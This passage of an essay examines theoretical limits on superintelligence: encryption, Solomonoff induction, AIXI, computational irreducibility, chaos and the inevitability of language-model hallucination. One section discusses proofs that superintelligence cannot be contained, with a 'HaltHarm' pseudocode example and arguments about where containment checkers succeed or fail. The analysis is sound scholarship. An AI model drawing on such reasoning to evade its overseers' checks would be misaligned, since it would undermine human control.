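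He is more convincing when he argues that small advantages can have large effects. From the 2016 ratings of the chess program Komodo and of Magnus Carlsen at his peak, he calculates that Komodo would score about 94% against Carlsen. If every game had a winner, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. A shipping company that cuts its costs by 1% or 2% more than its rivals can make much more money, because shipping profits are only a few per cent of sales. Many of an AI's advantages also have nothing to do with solving larger problems. For instance, a trained Go program can be copied in moments, whereas a human champion needs years of training.

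Gwern objects to Naam's calculation on the grounds that an AI could always match its own intelligence by copying itself, and that it need not spend a fixed amount of computing on its successor. If each improvement takes more computing than the last, it can use more machines. Improvement could matter even if it eventually stopped, since it might stop far above the human level. He thinks brains already show diminishing returns. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although he doubts that they are 113 times as intelligent, only people have been to the moon.

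### What complexity still limits

The strongest evidence for Gwern's case can also count against large gains from superintelligence. If today's programs can find a world tour within 0.0474% of the shortest, a superintelligence could shorten that tour by at most 0.0474%. Wherever existing software approximates the best answer this well, there is little left to improve. Gwern could answer that a superintelligence would gain its advantage elsewhere, by deciding which cities are worth visiting or inventing something better to sell. That seems right, but it means that we have to judge the gain task by task. He reaches a similar conclusion, and says that showing that computing requirements limit AI would take a much more detailed analysis than complexity classes provide.

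Approximation does not always work either. Before the Unique Games proof, David Zuckerman had shown that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can guarantee even a very rough approximation to the largest group of mutual friends in a network. A program may still do well on real networks, but a problem that somebody has deliberately made hard may have no helpful structure.

Encryption depends on such problems. Suppose the only way to read a message is to try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys. At 10¹⁸ keys a second, this takes up to 10 trillion years. Doubling the length of the key makes encrypting the message only moderately slower, but it multiplies the time needed to try every key by 3 × 10³⁸. A quantum computer would reduce the number of steps to about its square root, which is still 2¹²⁸ for the longer key. If there is no shortcut, a person with a laptop can encrypt a message that a superintelligence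 could not read even if it used every computer on Earth.

But nobody has proved that any cipher in common use has no shortcut. A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because it would show only that some cases are hard, while a cipher needs nearly every key to be hard to find. Basu and Sabin note that AI might find ways to break encryption even if P ≠ NP. The 3SUM hypothesis and the exponential time hypothesis turned out to be false within a month of each other, so human experts' failure to find a shortcut is now weaker evidence that none exists.

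One cipher needs no such assumption. If the key is completely random, at least as long as the message and never used again, then for every possible message of that length, some key would produce the same encrypted text. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the text gives no clue to which message is real, so neither intelligence nor computing power can help. An attacker could still steal the key, bug the room or tamper with the computer before its owner unpacks it. Gwern lists many such methods that the US National Security Agency has used, and says that the exact difficulty of the mathematics is "often among the least of the factors" that decide whether a system is secure.

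## What no computable mind can learn or predict in general

A computable mind cannot learn everything, even with unlimited time. Theorists study this limit with a game in which a source produces bits one at a time and a program called a predictor guesses each bit before it appears. The predictor learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. The game also covers predictions about text, pictures and weather records, since all of these can be written as bits.

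No program learns every computable sequence. For any predictor, some program prints a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. That program runs the predictor on the bits so far and prints the opposite of its guess.

### Always the opposite bit

Suppose predictor A guesses whichever bit has come up more often, or 1 if there is a tie, and each bit of the sequence is set to the opposite of A's guess. A's first guess is 1, so the first bit is 0. Now 0 is ahead, so A guesses 0 and the second bit is 1. That makes a tie, so A guesses 1 and the third bit is 0. The sequence continues in the simple pattern 010101, and A gets every bit wrong.

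Predictor B looks at the latest bit, finds the previous time that bit occurred, and guesses that the same bit will follow it again. If there is nothing to look up, it guesses 1. B learns A's sequence after two mistakes. But the sequence built to oppose B starts with 001 and then repeats 0011 forever, and B predicts every bit in it incorrectly.

A predictor that handled both patterns would fail on a third. As with the halting problem, each repair produces a new program with a new weakness. However, each computable sequence has a predictor that gets every bit right by running the program that prints the sequence.

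Guessing at random doesn't help. The AI researcher Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, explains that the opposing program can estimate the probability of each guess and print the bit the predictor is less likely to choose, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to reduce learning from experience to a formal method. According to *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), Putnam held that such a method should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, but no method can meet both conditions.

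### Solomonoff induction

A method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 meets Putnam's first condition but not his second. It treats every program as a hypothesis about where the bits come from and gives a program of L bits a weight of 1/2ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. It discards each program whose output conflicts with the bits observed so far, then predicts the next bit by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights.

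After the bits 0101010101, for instance, one program that still fits the data repeats 01 forever, while another prints those ten bits and then only 1s. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the weight of the first.

Solomonoff induction learns quickly. Let M be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the bits seen so far. If a 1,000-bit program produces the sequence, M always includes that program's weight, so it never drops below 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. Each time the method gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, M falls by at least half. This can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence continues.

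The same reasoning shows that no program can carry out the method. If one could, another program could print, at every step, a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. M would then fall by at least half at every step, which is impossible because M cannot fall below the weight of the program printing the sequence.

However, the method is limit-computable. A program can run all other programs in parallel and add each one's weight to M once its output matches the observed bits. This estimate of M only rises, but a prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall before it settles. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, also studied a version that ignores programs whose output eventually stops. For some universal machines, that version is not even limit-computable.

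Sterkenburg argues that a forecaster using such a method has to stop the calculation at some point and announce a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the forecaster's whole procedure is computable, so it fails to predict some computable sequence. If no program could make that decision, nobody knows how to carry out the procedure. An oracle does not solve the problem, because the same argument applies to all predictors that use that oracle.

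The choice of universal machine also matters, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats this choice, together with an oracle, as a description of the information accessible to the learner. It proves that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from the same starting point only to the extent that the predictor already contained information about the data. That is a good reason to regard Solomonoff induction as an ideal, but Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation to it if one picks the universal machine to suit that method. The ideal therefore gives little guidance about the assumptions that every real learner has to make.

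### AIXI

A general intelligence also has to act. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to an imagined agent called AIXI. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward. To choose an action, it considers every computable world that fits its experience so far, gives simpler worlds more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

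*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses AIXI as the end point of a scale of intelligence. The scale is the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average reward over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, though other agents can do better on particular tasks. In this picture, superintelligences could come ever closer to AIXI without reaching it.

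No program can compute AIXI's actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this using a world designed to work against the agent. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's actions. Someone could then build a computable world that runs the program, gives no reward as long as the agent does what the program would do, and gives the full reward forever once the agent does anything else. Since this world is computable, AIXI gives it some weight from the start, perhaps one in a million.

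As AIXI follows its program and receives no reward, it learns that this will continue, and its expected reward falls below a millionth of the maximum. But doing something else has an expected reward of at least a millionth of the maximum, because this world might be the real one. AIXI would therefore do something else, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI, as originally defined, is not even limit-computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and finding out that they are tied can be very hard. An agent that accepts an action within some small margin of the best avoids this problem. By also changing how the agent counts rewards in worlds that might end, they obtained a nearly optimal version that is limit-computable. Every version they studied is computable with an oracle at level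 3 of the series described earlier, where a halting oracle is level 1.

AIXI is also less ideal than its definition suggests. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its universal machine is badly chosen. For example, if its initial weights strongly favour worlds where any experiment leads to permanent disaster, it may never experiment and so never learn that the real world is safer.

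### How complex a general predictor must be

Since no program can learn every computable sequence, Legg asked whether a fairly simple program could learn all the simple ones. Simple here means having low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

A predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. Suppose that a predictor is 10,000 bits long, and that 100 more bits turn it into a program that prints the opposite of every guess. The predictor then fails on the sequence this program prints, whose complexity is at most 10,100 bits.

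Predictors of roughly that size exist. They use a trick similar to settling ten halting questions by knowing how many of the programs halt. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever, which takes about n bits. To predict the next bit of a sequence, it runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have printed at least as far as that bit. It then finds the first one whose output matches the sequence so far and predicts the bit that program printed next. It makes only finitely many mistakes and is always right after that.

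Legg's other main theorem limits what anyone can prove about such predictors. Suppose a sound formal system proved that a particular predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a billion bits. A short program could then search the system's proofs until it found such a proof, and print the predictor. The program would need only the axioms, a search routine and the number one billion, perhaps a few thousand bits in all. The predictor would then have a description of a few thousand bits, but it must have a complexity of about a billion bits, so the system contains no such proof. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems this limit applies from a complexity on the order of 1,000 bits.

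He concludes that beyond some point people will have to develop very general predictors, and agents that learn from rewards, by experiment. However, the theorem only rules out proving that a predictor learns *every* sequence up to some high complexity, so a narrower guarantee may still be provable.

The sequences that create these limits are also so slow to compute that nobody could produce much of them. Legg describes a simple predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute for all but finitely many n. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and bases its prediction on the first one whose output matches the sequence so far.

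Legg's simple predictor is just as impractical, because after 100 bits it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. In practice, then, a learner is limited mostly by how quickly it finds a good hypothesis, which depends on its assumptions and on the data. There is also no universal test for good assumptions. In *Undecidability of Learnability*, Caro (2021) proved for several standard definitions of learning that no algorithm can tell, for every machine-learning model, whether that model can learn successfully.

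### Predicting what other programs will do

The best-known application of these limits to superintelligence concerns safety. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, imagine a checker that reads any program together with its input and determines whether running it would harm people. They prove that no such checker can exist. For any program T and input I, consider this program:

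```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I, cut off from the outside world
    do something that harms people
```

The program harms people if and only if T halts on I, so a checker that was right about every such program would solve the halting problem.

The proof is correct, but it supports much less than the paper's title suggests. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is also pessimistic about controlling AI, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs. Like Rice's theorem, the result doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program, such as one designed to be easy to analyse.

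Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that studying restricted kinds of program would not help, because a superintelligence would be able to simulate any Turing machine and would take the state of the world as its input. But a program that can simulate any Turing machine may still be easy to judge, depending on how the simulation can affect the world. Suppose a program runs whatever program it receives and can do nothing except switch on a lamp when that program halts. Nobody can always predict whether the lamp will come on, but if switching it on is harmless, so is the program, whatever its input. If the program instead carries out any action that the simulated program requests, including harmful ones, whether it will cause harm is again undecidable.

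Their definition of containment is also very strict, because it requires a system to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A system that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe fails the second requirement, but it may be what a cautious operator wants, as with the software for the railway switch.

Containment remains difficult despite these replies. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that harm can be defined precisely. For an AI that talks to people, harm might come from a persuasive sentence, and no one knows how to write a formal specification that rules out harmful sentences while leaving the AI useful. Claude's proofs about software libraries dealt with crashes and memory errors, which are much easier to define. The difficulty of defining harm comes from the subject matter and would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

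Alfonseca and colleagues also infer from Rice's theorem that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. The theorem rules out a test that works on every program's code, but people can still judge a particular system by what it does, which is how they learned that AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The same limit applies to a computable superintelligence, S, because a program like D can run a copy of S and do something other than what S predicts. Two superintelligences that try to predict each other face a practical version of this problem, because neither can fully simulate the other, including the other's simulation of it, and still finish first.

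AIXI's hypotheses are all computable worlds, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues cite *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* as an extension of the theory that deals with both cases.

None of this means that people are unpredictable. To defeat S's prediction, a person has to know the prediction, and someone who cannot run a copy of S will know it only if S reveals it. A superintelligence that kept its predictions to itself might forecast a person's choices very well without contradicting any theorem.

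### Computational irreducibility

Even when a program's behaviour is decidable, running it may be the quickest way to find out what it does. Wolfram calls such behaviour computationally irreducible. He developed the idea by studying cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule.

In the automaton called rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and otherwise becomes 0. If the first row has a single 1, any cell's value after a billion steps is easy to work out, because a formula gives it from the binary digits of the cell's position and the number of steps. In rule 30, a cell's new value depends on its own value as well as its neighbours', and the result looks random. In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether computing the nth value of the central cell takes at least about n steps. Nobody had proved at the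 time that it does.

Some claims about computational irreducibility are theorems, while others are conjectures about particular systems. The time hierarchy theorem rules out a general shortcut for finding out what programs do within a given number of steps. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a formal definition under which, roughly, a process is irreducible if any method of finding its nth state has to go through approximately the same steps as simulating it. The paper proves that no method of finding the nth state of such a process is faster than simulation, but this does not establish that any given natural process is irreducible.

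Wolfram's broader claim, that many natural systems are irreducible, is a conjecture. It is also hard to make precise because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer, as *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* points out. The evidence that a particular system is irreducible is usually that nobody has found a shortcut. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis makes that fairly weak evidence about what a superintelligence might find.

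A predictor also rarely needs every detail. An engineer predicts the pressure in a tyre without following the molecules of air. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped the cells of automata into blocks and kept only a summary of each block. In some automata, the summaries followed a simpler rule of their own, so one can predict the large-scale pattern without tracking individual cells. At least one of these automata can act as a universal computer.

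### Chaos

Even if the equations that govern the weather are computable, it is hard to predict because forecasters lack exact information about the starting point. In a chaotic system like the weather, small differences at the start grow roughly exponentially, so a forecast fails once the error in the initial measurement has grown too large.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives the example of an object whose position each second is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. The object starts at 0.5 metres, so its next position is −1.65. If the initial measurement is off by a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, the forecast becomes useless after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends this only to 74 seconds, because each additional decimal place adds about four seconds. Even with a measurement accurate to the Planck length,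 which the paper takes to be the smallest that physics allows, the forecast would last only about three times as long as the original 49 seconds.

Mathematicians can prove this kind of error growth for some simple equations, but the limit on forecasting real weather is an estimate based on models. The paper cites research that puts it at 15 to 16 days for local forecasts, no matter how good the data is, and that limit would also apply to a superintelligence.

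The paper also argues that superintelligent machines would be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. That is too strong, because many things that people want to predict, such as whether a bridge will hold or a proof is valid, are not chaotic. An agent can also often control what it cannot predict. Nobody can say far in advance how a broomstick balanced on a hand will wobble, but a person can keep it upright by making small corrections.

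The paper's evidence from chess is not convincing either. When the program Stockfish examined 2³⁰ positions, it was no more likely to choose the move favoured by a still longer search than when it examined 2²³. But Stockfish also ran that longer search, so its moves were judged only by its own standard. The paper acknowledges that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, beat Stockfish decisively. Much better play was evidently possible, even though extra search by Stockfish did not find it.

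### Whether language models must make mistakes

Researchers have also applied the diagonal argument to language models, since these are programs. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues that every computable language model must "hallucinate", which here means giving any answer other than the correct one. The proof lists all the models in some class and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to the hundredth question is instead defined to differ from the answers of all the first hundred models, and likewise for every other question, each model is wrong infinitely often.

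The proof chooses its "correct answers" to differ from the models' answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and acknowledges that it needs a standard of truth defined outside the list of models. The result may not hold for a standard chosen in advance. If the questions are all sums, for instance, an ordinary calculator program with enough memory is always right. The theorem therefore means that no model is right under every possible standard of truth. The limit does apply to some real subjects. For example, any model that answers either "halts" or "never halts" for every program must be wrong about infinitely many of them.

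Mistakes can still be rare, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues. Suppose that users' questions follow a fixed probability distribution. Although infinitely many questions are possible, some finite set of them accounts for at least 99.9999% of what users ask. A model that answers those correctly is wrong on at most one question in a million on average, even if it is wrong about the infinitely many others. This argument does not provide the answers, and a table of them could be far too large to store.

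A model can also decline to answer. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate, and counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. Such a failure does not mislead anyone, however. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never says anything false, so the diagonal argument shows only that a model must either make mistakes or leave some questions unanswered. The practical difficulty is to abstain when the answer would be wrong without also abstaining when it would be right.

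*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that developers should aim to reduce and manage errors instead of eliminating them, and that models need outside help, such as document searches and human checks. The advice is sensible, but the theorem is a poor reason for it. A model connected to a fixed collection of documents is still a program, so the diagonal argument applies to it too. Searching helps because most errors that users complain about, such as an invented reference to a court case, concern facts that someone has already written down.
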